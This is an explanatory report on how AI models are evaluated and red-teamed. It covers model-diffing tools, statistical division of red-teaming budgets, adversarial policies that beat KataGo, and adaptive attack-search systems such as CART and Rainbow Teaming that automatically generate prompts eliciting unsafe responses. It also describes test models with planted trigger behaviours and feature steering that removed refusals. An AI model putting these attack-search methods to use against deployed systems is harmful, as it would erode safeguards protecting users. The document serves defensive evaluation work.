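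A fixed set of prompts may miss a rare difference between models, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team built an agent that writes its own prompts. The agent has up to ten rounds in which it can request up to five responses to a prompt from each model, form a hypothesis and test it with new prompts. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with different starting prompts.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the internal activations of two models on the same text. A crosscoder is a network that learns one dictionary of features for both models, even if their designs differ. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features because those help reconstruct both models' activations, so the paper reserves part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models can use.

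These searches found differences that ordinary scores do not show. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had nearly equal perplexity on the text that Tjuatja and Neubig used (9.86 and 9.80 per word), yet comparisons between the two families produced the most distinct groups. For example, Llama 2 was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo 2 at commas. The chat version of Llama 2 had a much worse perplexity (13.91) than the original but did better in 17 of the 26 groups that separated the two. Larger models did better on archaic spellings and dialect, which is some direct evidence that models differ on uncommon text.

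With both of their methods, Kempf and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview version's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's. According to Google DeepMind's agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

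### Testing the descriptions

A language model can write a convincing description of a difference between two models that doesn't exist. The strictest way to check its descriptions is to test it on models whose differences researchers already know.

| Known difference | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two small models' ratings of all 100 million eight-digit sequences | Model-diff | Estimated ratios within about 5% of the true ones |
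| Training on risky financial advice | Both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested | Found |
| Training to assume that the user is a woman | The same two methods, and Google DeepMind's agent | Missed by all three |
| French replies to English prompts of under 30 words | Google DeepMind's agent | Behaviour and trigger found |
| Different indentation in Python code if the prompt mentions an animal | Google DeepMind's agent | Behaviour found, trigger missed |
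| British spelling if the prompt contains spelling errors | Google DeepMind's agent | Behaviour and trigger missed |
| No difference (two identical models) | Google DeepMind's agent | Few false reports |

The three rows with triggers describe single runs that the team published as examples, so they don't show how often the agent succeeds. Overall, the agent was better at identifying a behaviour than its trigger. This is a serious weakness when the trigger is rare. If an evaluator learns that a model's indentation has changed, but not that the change affects only prompts about animals, they can't tell which users will notice it or how many.

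An agent that saw only one model's responses was usually worse at detecting subtle changes, such as responses that were 10% longer, because a slightly longer answer doesn't look unusual without another model's answer to compare it with.

When nobody knows the true differences, researchers can check whether a description holds for new prompts. Kempf and colleagues did this with 500 prompts that the methods had not seen. They defined a description's frequency f as the share of prompts to which it applies, and its accuracy a as the share of those on which it names the right model. Some earlier work combined these into a single number, the share of prompts on which the description is right minus the share on which it is wrong:

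f · (2a − 1).

One description was that the model trained on risky advice gives harmful advice. It applied to only 3.4% of the prompts but identified the right model every time, for a score of 0.034. An almost useless description that applied to every prompt and identified the right model 51.7% of the time would get the same score. Reporting frequency and accuracy separately keeps rare but reliable differences from looking trivial.

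Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether their groups predicted differences in the text that models generate, and not only in the probabilities that models assign to existing text. They picked eight strings, such as "https" and the comma, and generated 500 texts with each of two models. For six of the strings, the model predicted to use the string more used it significantly more often. They did not correct for testing eight predictions at once, and only three of the six results remain significant if the 5% threshold is divided by eight.

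The natural way to test an internal feature is to change it and observe how the model's behaviour changes. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it had previously refused. Amplifying the feature made the model produce propaganda. A feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. These results are good evidence that the features affect behaviour.

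These findings are weaker evidence that the method can find differences nobody suspects. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, though the copyright feature was new to them. Most features the method assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference, so the researchers first filtered them for potentially concerning ones. In a test on artificial data, reserving part of the dictionary helped the crosscoder find more of the features that truly belonged to one model, but it usually also produced more false ones.

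### Differences the tools missed

The most informative failure involves the model that assumed its users were women, because three methods missed it. Kempf and colleagues found that few WildChat prompts gave the model a chance to make this assumption, and that it rarely did so even on those, which explains why the two methods with fixed prompts failed. The third, Google DeepMind's agent, could have asked what to wear to a wedding, which the model was trained to answer in a way that revealed its assumption, but none of the differences the agent reported involved gender.

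All three methods instead correctly reported that the model gave shorter or plainer answers than the original. Google DeepMind's team attributes this to the test model, because its training had changed much more than the intended behaviour. But a commercial update can also change many things at once, and a conspicuous, harmless change would then draw an evaluator's attention away from a rare one in the same way.

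Methods that look for recurring patterns are especially likely to miss rare differences. If a difference shows up on one prompt in 1,000, a set of 1,000 prompts will contain one example on average, which is too few to form a group. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal what was missed, because it checks only the descriptions a method has already produced. Kempf and colleagues note that they can't determine from their evaluation whether a method has missed a real difference.

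Model-diff searches only texts to which at least one of the two models assigns high probability. It therefore skips texts to which both assign low probability, which would include many unfamiliar inputs. Its tests on real models also used short texts (25 or 100 tokens) and models no newer than Llama 2.

Crosscoders need access to a model's internal activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Their results also vary with the random seed. Across five training runs, the broad "CCP alignment" feature appeared every time, a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four runs, and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a blog post about the project, describes the method as a screening tool and says the researchers had not yet applied it to frontier models.

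### When a disagreement is not an error

In the competition between image classifiers, both classifiers were right on about a third of the selected photographs. The share of disagreements in which both models are right can be much larger when a task has many acceptable answers.

*Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested 16 language models on writing configuration files for services that automatically build and test software. The 3,363 tasks came from the services' documentation, and the example given there served as the reference. On 852 tasks, at least one output was very similar to the reference and at least one was very different. Ghaleb examined 86 of these, chosen at random, to find out why.

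| Main reason for the gap | Cases |
|---|---|
| The reference was a fragment and some models wrote a complete file, or the reverse | 51 |
| The reference was not the kind of file the task called for | 15 |
| More than one answer was valid | 2 |
| A low-scoring output was broken | 18 |

Only 21% of the cases involved a genuine failure (95% confidence interval roughly 14% to 31%). Counting every hard-to-classify case as a failure would raise the figure only to 37%. In one task, the reference was a single line about permissions. GPT-4o reproduced the line and scored close to 1, while two versions of CodeLlama wrote a complete, valid file containing the same setting and scored close to 0.

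The other disagreements still reflect real differences in behaviour. Ghaleb instructed the models to write a minimal file with nothing unnecessary, so a model that wrote a full file for a one-line setting arguably didn't follow the instructions. For one of the four services, GPT-4o wrote fragments 80% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 2%. A developer who wants a line to paste into an existing file would prefer GPT-4o, while one who needs a working file would prefer GPT-4.1. An evaluator who counted this difference as an error would draw the wrong conclusion about which model is more capable.

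What disagreement between models reveals therefore depends on the task. In 67% of the photographs that Wang and colleagues selected, at least one classifier was wrong. For the internet provider's prices, no answer is objectively correct, so disagreement can show only that the models have different priorities.

Random variation can also make models appear to differ when they don't. Suppose an evaluator compares a chatbot with an identical copy of itself, and each gives an odd response to one prompt in 1,000 by chance. On a pool of one million prompts, the two would appear to disagree about 2,000 times. Choosing the largest disagreements makes this worse, because it favors the oddest responses. The evaluator can remove most of these cases by sampling both models again on the selected prompts, though this would also remove a real failure that occurs only once in many responses.

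### When agreement hides an error

A search for disagreement misses the mistakes that models share, which can be numerous. Wang and colleagues report an example from ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that tend to mislead classifiers. VGG16BN and ResNet34, the two models that their competition separated, gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the photographs, or 42%.

The more often two models give the same wrong answer, the more errors a search for disagreements misses. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions and both are wrong on 12%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, about the rate Kim and colleagues found on a leaderboard, they share a mistake on 7.2% of all questions. The search then misses 36% of each model's errors. At a rate of 90%, it would miss 54%.

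Adding a third model helps only if it gives a different answer where the first two agree. A model from another developer is a better choice than a closely related one, but it may still make the same mistake. To find mistakes that all the models share, the evaluator needs an answer key or a human expert.

### From selected inputs to ordinary use

Rates measured on the selected inputs don't describe ordinary use. If a classifier misclassifies 60% of the photographs in a maximum discrepancy competition, its error rate on ordinary photographs might still be 5%. Wang and colleagues say that their competition compares models with each other but doesn't measure their absolute performance.

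An evaluator who selects at random from all the disagreements, instead of taking the largest, can recover one useful figure. Let D be the disagreement rate in the whole pool, a the share of the judged disagreements on which only model A is right, and b the share on which only model B is right. Since the models' accuracy can differ only where their answers do,

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = D · (a − b).

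In the three-region example, the models disagree on 1.64% of inputs. Suppose the evaluator judges 100 randomly chosen disagreements and finds that only A is right on 45, only B on 35 and neither on 20. Model A's estimated lead is then 1.64% × 0.10, or 0.16 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.15 points. Judging 100 random inputs from the whole pool would give a standard error of about 1.15 points, nearly eight times as large. If the evaluator deliberately samples some disagreements more often than others, the estimate needs weights to correct for this.

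The formula gives the difference between the models but not the accuracy of either, because it leaves out the inputs on which they agree. To estimate accuracy, the evaluator also has to judge some of those inputs. If the evaluator found no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen agreements, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate among agreements at 1%. Agreements make up more than 98% of the traffic in this example, so the models could still make the same mistake on almost 1% of all inputs, compared with the 1.64% on which they disagree.

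## How should a red-teaming budget be divided among regions?

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs on which a system fails. Each test takes computing time or an expert's attention, so a red team has to divide its budget between common and rare inputs. The best division depends on the team's goal.

If the disagreement rates in the earlier three-region example were one model's failure rates, the model would fail on 1% of inputs in the common region (94% of traffic), 6% in the uncommon region (5% of traffic) and 40% in the rarest (1% of traffic), or 1.64% overall. A team with 1,000 tests could divide them in several ways. The standard errors below are in percentage points.

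| Goal | Common | Uncommon | Rarest | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, rarest region | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the traffic (proportional) | 940 | 50 | 10 | 0.38 | 15.5 | 16 |
| Estimate the overall rate (Neyman) | 848 | 108 | 44 | 0.35 | 7.4 | 33 |
| Estimate every region equally well | 32 | 184 | 784 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 325 |
| Have a 95% chance of a failure in each region | 299 | 49 | 6 | 0.60 | 20 | 8 |
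| Find as many failures as possible | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | No estimate | 1.5 | 400 |

### Where the numbers come from

Proportional allocation gives each region a share of the budget equal to its share of traffic. It estimates the overall rate slightly better than a purely random sample of 1,000 messages, which has a standard error of 0.40 points, but the rarest region gets only ten tests, which reveal little about it.

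To find the best division for estimating the overall rate, let n_r be the number of tests in region r, w_r its share of traffic and p_r its failure rate. A single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of s_r = √(p_r(1 − p_r)), and the estimate of the overall rate has a variance of

V = Σ w_r² · s_r² / n_r.

One more test in region r reduces V by about w_r² · s_r² / n_r². If this reduction were larger in one region than in another, the team could improve the estimate by moving a test to the region with the larger reduction. The best division therefore makes the reduction equal in every region, so n_r is proportional to w_r · s_r. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies it to testing machine-learning systems. Here, w_r · s_r is 0.0935, 0.0119 and 0.0049, which gives 848, 108 and 44 tests. The rarest region's share of the tests is over four times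 its share of traffic because its results vary most.

Equal precision requires s_r² / n_r to be the same in every region, so n_r is proportional to s_r² and doesn't depend on traffic. The rarest region then gets 78% of the tests. Every region has a standard error of about 1.75 points, but the common region has 94% of the weight in the overall estimate, so the overall standard error rises to 1.65 points.

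The detection rule sets the chance of seeing no failures in a region, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which rounds up to 299, 49 and 6 tests for the three regions, or 354 in total. Most of the tests go to the region with the lowest failure rate, because failures there are the hardest to find. Each region has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of seeing a failure in all three is 86%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 406, 66 and 8 tests, or 480 in total.

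The expected number of failures is Σ n_r · p_r. Each test moved from the common region to the rarest adds 0.39 to this sum, so it reaches its maximum only when the rarest region gets every test. The 400 failures might all be examples of one fault, and the team would learn nothing about the other 99% of the traffic. Leung, Tse and colleagues propose counting distinct failures instead in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*. If each region had exactly one fault, 1,000 tests on the rarest region could find only one, while 480 tests allocated by the detection rule would probably find all three.

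### Serving more than one goal

A team can often improve its estimate for a rare region with little loss of precision in the overall estimate, because overall precision changes slowly near the Neyman division. Compared with proportional allocation, dividing the 1,000 tests into 710, 90 and 200 lowers the standard error in the rarest region from 15.5 points to 3.5, and the overall standard error from 0.38 points to 0.37.

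Neyman allocation is also not always best for making decisions. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) studies a team that collects labels until it has enough evidence to decide on a new version of a model. Under Neyman allocation, the team can end up rarely labelling some prompts where a bad result would matter a great deal to the decision, so the evidence builds up slowly.

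### Severity and cost

Failures differ in how much harm they do. If v_r is the harm from one failure in region r, the team may want to estimate the expected harm per message, Σ v_r · w_r · p_r. Tests may also differ in cost, c_r. The derivation is the same as before, except that the team now compares the reduction in variance per unit of money, v_r² · w_r² · s_r² / (n_r² · c_r). The best division is

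n_r ∝ v_r · w_r · s_r / √c_r.

Suppose a failure in the rarest region does 20 times as much harm as one elsewhere. If every test costs the same, the division changes from 848, 108 and 44 tests to 460, 58 and 482. If each test in the rarest region also costs four times as much, perhaps because a doctor has to judge the response, the same budget buys about 310, 39 and 162 tests, and about 65% of the money goes to the rarest region.

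The result depends heavily on the severity weights, which are judgements. Someone who thought failures in the rarest region were only five times as harmful would give that region 189 tests instead of 482 at equal cost. Adding severity doesn't fix the problem with counting failures, because a team that maximises total harm found per unit of money will still spend everything on the region with the highest v_r · p_r / c_r.

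### When nobody knows the failure rates

All these rules except proportional allocation use failure rates, which the tests are meant to measure, so teams often run a pilot first to estimate them. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), a position paper, describes a two-step version for language models, in which the evaluator asks each question a few times, estimates how much the results vary and divides the remaining budget by Neyman's rule.

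A small pilot can lead to a badly divided budget when failures are rare. With 30 pilot tests in each region of the example, there is a 74% chance of finding no failures in the common region. That region's estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so the formula would give it no further tests, even though it produces 57% of all failures.

One simple remedy is to add an imaginary pass and an imaginary failure to each region's pilot results. If the pilot finds 0, 2 and 12 failures, the adjusted rates are 3%, 9% and 41%, which give a final division of about 890, 80 and 30. Although the first two rates are well above the true ones, the overall standard error is still 0.35 points. Moderate errors in the guessed rates make the overall estimate only slightly worse, but a guess of zero can make it far worse.

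Teams can also use a smaller model to guess the variation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a 2-billion-parameter model to predict where a 9-billion-parameter model's results would vary. On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU exam questions, this reduced the mean squared error to 83.7% of that from random sampling, so the same accuracy would require about 16% fewer labels. Equal and proportional allocation reduced the error only to about 91%.

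An automatic predictor can also be wrong with high confidence. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), an automatic judge gave nearly perfect scores to one group of items, which implied that human verdicts on them would hardly vary. The allocation rule therefore cut that group's quota from 25 human labels to 5, even though the group contributed substantial uncertainty. Setting a minimum number of tests per region protects against this, and some systems also shift testing effort between regions as results arrive.

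### Is dividing the inputs worth it?

Software engineers have debated a similar question since the 1970s. Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into groups and tests each group, while random testing draws from all inputs at once. Partition testing seems better because it uses knowledge of the program and leaves no group out.

In simulations, Duran and Ntafos (1984) found surprisingly little difference between testing inputs at random and dividing them into groups to test separately. They used 25 or 50 groups and ran one test in each. Each group had a 2% chance that nearly all its inputs would fail; otherwise, fewer than 5% would. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, note that 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 tests divided among the groups. If dividing the inputs takes more effort than running seven extra tests, random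 testing is more efficient.

Hamlet and Taylor varied the simulation and got much the same result until they made failure-prone groups less likely to come up in random testing. The gap between partition and random testing in the chance of finding a failure then grew from 10 percentage points to as much as 23. Making the groups more uniform had little effect. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. A red team therefore benefits more from knowing which regions are likely to fail than from drawing neat boundaries around them.

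These were simulations, so they couldn't show when partition testing is guaranteed to help. In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved that if all groups are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. They also showed that it can be much worse if the failures lie in groups that get too few tests.

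Chen and Yu later extended the guarantee to groups of different sizes, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review this work. The guarantee follows from the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so with N tests and an overall failure rate p,

Π (1 − p_r)^(n_r) ≤ (1 − p)^N.

The left side is the chance that proportional testing finds no failures, and the right side is the chance that random testing finds none. Chen and Yu also proved that no other division has this guarantee for every program. If a region gets less than its share, all the failures might be in that region, and random testing would then be more likely to find one. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure with 100 tests in the three-region example, first with the usual failure rates and then with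 failures only in the common region, where the rate stays at 1%.

| Division of 100 tests | Failures in all three regions | Failures only in the common region |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 61% |
| Proportional (94, 5, 1) | 83% | 61% |
| Equal (34, 33, 33) | Over 99.9% | 29% |

The guarantee is weak, because it means only that proportional allocation won't do worse than random testing. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, researchers planted errors in published programs and tested them with one input from each of many equal groups. The average improvement over random testing was about 7.5%. Chen and colleagues say that proportional allocation is not the best strategy in general, and recommend it for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. A red team usually knows something, such as which topics caused trouble in the previous model.

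Chen and Yu measured a group's size by the number of possible inputs it contains. Chatbot evaluators can't count those inputs, but the same proof works with each group's share of traffic if "random testing" means sampling real messages.

Hamlet and Taylor also distinguish between looking for failures and building confidence that a program works. Strange inputs are suited to finding failures but not to building confidence, because they don't represent daily use. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, a 1998 Bell Labs study, argued that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. The results are compatible if the benefit of partition testing depends on how inputs are grouped and how tests are divided among the groups, as Weyuker and Jeng's analysis implies.

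### Failures that nobody has listed

A list of regions covers only what its makers thought of, so a team should keep part of the budget for inputs outside it. Holding back 100 of the 1,000 tests raises the overall standard error under Neyman allocation only from 0.35 to 0.37 points. The team could use the reserved tests for messages that fit none of its categories well, or for ideas from people who didn't write the list.

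The team can also estimate how much it has missed. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen messages reveal several kinds of failure, 12 of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message reveals a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests) = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

If a kind of failure occurs with probability q, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n tests is n · q · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves q · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the first n − 1 tests miss it and the next one finds it. Summing over all kinds of failure shows that the estimate equals, on average, the chance that the next test after the first n − 1 finds a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method while working on German Enigma codes, and *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing by treating program behaviours as ecologists treat undiscovered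 species.

The worst-case guarantee is loose. A bound that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes from earlier work puts the estimate, with probability 1 − γ, within

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the true value. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points. Getting it down to one point would take about 257,000 tests. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution, however, and the usual error is much smaller. Chance variation in a count of about 12 would move the estimate by only about 0.35 points.

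*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit that stays valid even if the team checks it repeatedly and stops whenever it likes. The method also works when one session contains several kinds of failure. In a comparison where the researchers knew the true value, its limits held at least 95% of the time, as intended. Limits based on Good–Turing held every time, which suggests they were higher than necessary.

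If no test has failed, the team can count kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, because an error would be one of the behaviours not yet seen. The rule of three often gives a tighter bound. If eight behaviours each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests without a failure, Good–Turing would give 0.8%, while the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 0.3%. Good–Turing is more useful once some failures have appeared and the team wants to know how many kinds remain.

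The method requires independent tests from a single distribution. If the team used the equal-precision division, 12 singletons in 1,000 tests would describe a mix in which 78% of messages come from the rarest region. To estimate the chance of a new kind of failure in deployment, the team has to calculate a separate figure for each region and weight it by that region's share of traffic. The separate figures also show where the next test is most likely to find something new. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses such figures to choose among sources of inputs.

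Even a region on the list may have too few tests. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing to estimate the share of deployment that falls in situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In the three-region example, proportional allocation leaves 1% of the traffic in regions with fewer than 30 tests and 6% in regions with fewer than 60. Neither figure reflects how harmful the unseen failures might be.

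### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Traffic shares predict how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but an attacker doesn't have to send ordinary traffic. In the example, only 0.4% of real messages both come from the rarest region and fail. An attacker could send only messages from that region and succeed 40% of the time, or find one prompt that works and repeat it. The relevant measure is then the highest failure rate an attacker can find with reasonable effort, not the average.

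By the rule of three, putting an upper limit of 1% on a region's failure rate takes about 300 tests with no failures, however much traffic the region gets. The limit applies only to inputs drawn at random from the region. A model's behaviour can depend on a trigger, such as an exact phrase, that random tests will almost never contain.

Programs that play the board game Go show how large the gap between average and worst-case performance can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary, an opponent program, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo rather than to play Go well. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

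The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. Although amateur players could beat the adversary, it won 97% of games when KataGo considered about 4,000 positions per move, already a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo considered 10 million.

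As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, although many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games at about 4,000 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, in case its design had caused the weakness.

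| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions considered per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

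The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary's win rate against the nine-round program fell from 81% to 4% when that program considered 4,096 positions per move. The defended programs also usually beat the adversaries they had trained against. But most of the successful new attacks differed so little from the ring strategy that a human player would find them no harder to handle.

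Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which a tester who only replayed the ring attack would have missed: it gave away two stones for no reason. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after training with 6% of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

The Go results give red teams a reason to spend part of the budget on new attacks after every fix, including variations on attacks the fix appears to stop. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so a team that only reran old attacks would skip the part of the work that took the most computation.

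## What has adaptive allocation of red-teaming achieved?

The fixed rules for dividing a budget need estimates of failure rates before testing starts. An adaptive search updates its estimates after every test and moves the remaining budget towards regions where it has found failures. Experiments show that adaptive search can find far more failures with the same number of tests. There is much less evidence that it helps with rare failures, and the number of failures it finds is a poor basis for comparing models.

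### How Thompson sampling works

Red teams often divide inputs into risk categories, such as privacy or medical advice. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses the category for each test in four steps:

1. Describe each category's unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, the current belief. After f failures in n tests, the belief is Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1). Before any tests, this makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely.
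2. Draw one random value from each belief.
3. Test the category with the highest draw.
4. Update that category's belief with the result.

When a category has had few tests, its failure rate is still uncertain, so a value drawn at random from the distribution over that rate is occasionally high, and the category gets another test. If a category has had many failures, the draws are high most of the time, so it is tested often.

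Early luck can still leave a category with too few tests. Suppose a model fails 50% of medical tests and 40% of legal ones, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The last two columns show the mean of the evaluator's belief about each failure rate, (f + 1)/(n + 2), after the round.

| Round | Medical draw | Legal draw | Test and result | Medical belief | Legal belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | Medical, pass | 33% | 50% |
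| 2 | 0.48 | 0.22 | Medical, pass | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.64 | Legal, failure | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.58 | Legal, failure | 25% | 75% |

The next test now has only a 5% chance of being medical, although the model fails more often on medical tests. As legal results accumulate, the belief about the legal failure rate will narrow around 40%, and the chance of a medical test will rise to about 22%. A long run would probably correct the mistake, but a run of 20 tests might end before that happens.

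A category whose failure rate really is lower still gets few tests in a longer run. In the three-region example, Thompson sampling would send all but a few dozen of 1,000 tests to the rarest region. That is close to the split that finds the most failures and, like that split, it reveals little about the rest of the traffic.

### A replay of airline tasks

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested the method on 824 recorded trials in which a GPT-4o agent handled 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Each scenario had an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. The paper's version of Thompson sampling multiplies each draw by this score. It also predicts failure rates from scenario features, such as whether a payment is involved, which gives it some information about untried scenarios.

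They added up the impact scores of the failures each method found and compared the total with the highest possible for that number of trials. The two simple rules in the table choose the top-ranked scenario 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
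| Failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling reached 86.1% of the maximum, compared with 24.9% for uniform allocation. A simpler rule, which multiplies the observed failure rate by impact, reached 82.1%, so most of the gain doesn't require Thompson sampling. With 100 trials, the simpler rule was slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. With 300 and 500 trials, Thompson sampling was clearly ahead.

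The advantage over uniform allocation shrinks at larger budgets partly because the recorded trials run out. After 700 of the 824 trials, any method must have found most of the failures. An evaluator running live trials could keep repeating the scenarios that fail, so the advantage might not shrink in the same way.

The failures in this experiment were also common. The study's cost figures imply that uniform allocation found about 22 failures in 50 trials and Thompson sampling about 44. If the agent had failed only once in 1,000 trials, 50 trials would have had a 95% chance of containing no failures to guide the search. The counts also include repeated failures on the same scenario, so the 44 failures may represent only a few distinct problems.

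A replay can't show whether a search would find a failure that isn't in the recordings, because it can't include new scenarios or new follow-ups to odd responses. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury repeated each comparison 30 times, but they reshuffled the same trials each time. Their significance tests therefore provide little evidence about other agents or other kinds of work.

### Writing new tests during the search

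*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes new tests, a second is the target, and a third judges the results. The system tries each of 12 risk categories early in the run, then uses Thompson sampling for most later choices. It also instructs the test writer to vary features such as language and format, so that the search doesn't keep producing copies of one successful test.

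In an illustrative 99-round run, the first failure came on the 13th test. From that test on, two categories received 58 of the 87 tests (67%), compared with the 17% they would have received under an equal split.

This single run shows that the search concentrates tests as intended, but not that it found the two worst categories. The other ten categories received about four tests each, including the initial one. Even if a category passed all four, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 53%.

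In larger experiments on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, CART found failures more often than a fixed set of prompts did wherever both results were available. However, CART also rewrites the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing categories well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate each component's effect. They could have measured the effect of choosing categories by giving the same test writer an equal number of tests in every category.

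### Searching for variety

Thompson sampling favours categories that have already produced failures. A quality-diversity search instead looks for a strong example of every kind of test, so it can put more effort into kinds where it has found nothing.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten prompt styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. In each round, the system picks a prompt from the grid and a cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and another compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current one. The cell then holds whichever prompt produced the more unsafe response.

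After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid produced unsafe responses from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The search worked better when it could adapt prompts from other cells than when it improved each cell separately, which suggests that a successful prompt in one region can help find successful prompts in another. Those models are now old, but later systems such as *RainbowPlus* (2025) also use quality-diversity search.

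The 92% figure means that the search found a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 combinations, not that the models fail on 92% of inputs. A combination would count the same whether one prompt in a million worked or half of them did.

### Assigning regions to human testers

Human testers also tend to return to weaknesses they know. To spread their effort, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave 225 testers randomly generated instructions. These specified which rule to try to make the model break, what kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, a demographic group. The testers chose their own topics and produced 8,360 dialogues.

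Random assignment makes it possible to compare failure rates between groups. The researchers found that combinations of race and gender predicted failures better than race and gender did separately (p = 0.004 for hate speech and p = 0.016 for stereotypes). An adaptive search might have tested some of those combinations too rarely to reveal this.

The drawback is that the number of dialogues grows with the number of combinations. Ten rules, 6 kinds of use and 8 groups make 480 combinations, so 50 dialogues for each would total 24,000.

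To check coverage, Weidinger and colleagues also sorted STAR's dialogues into 20 embedding clusters, together with dialogues from two other red-teaming programmes and real conversations in which users had flagged a problem. Three clusters (advice, software and images, and refusals) contained 55% of the flagged conversations but only 2% of STAR's dialogues. STAR focused on particular harms, so it wasn't meant to match those complaints. The other two programmes had looser instructions, but their dialogues also clustered around a few themes and missed much of what users had flagged.

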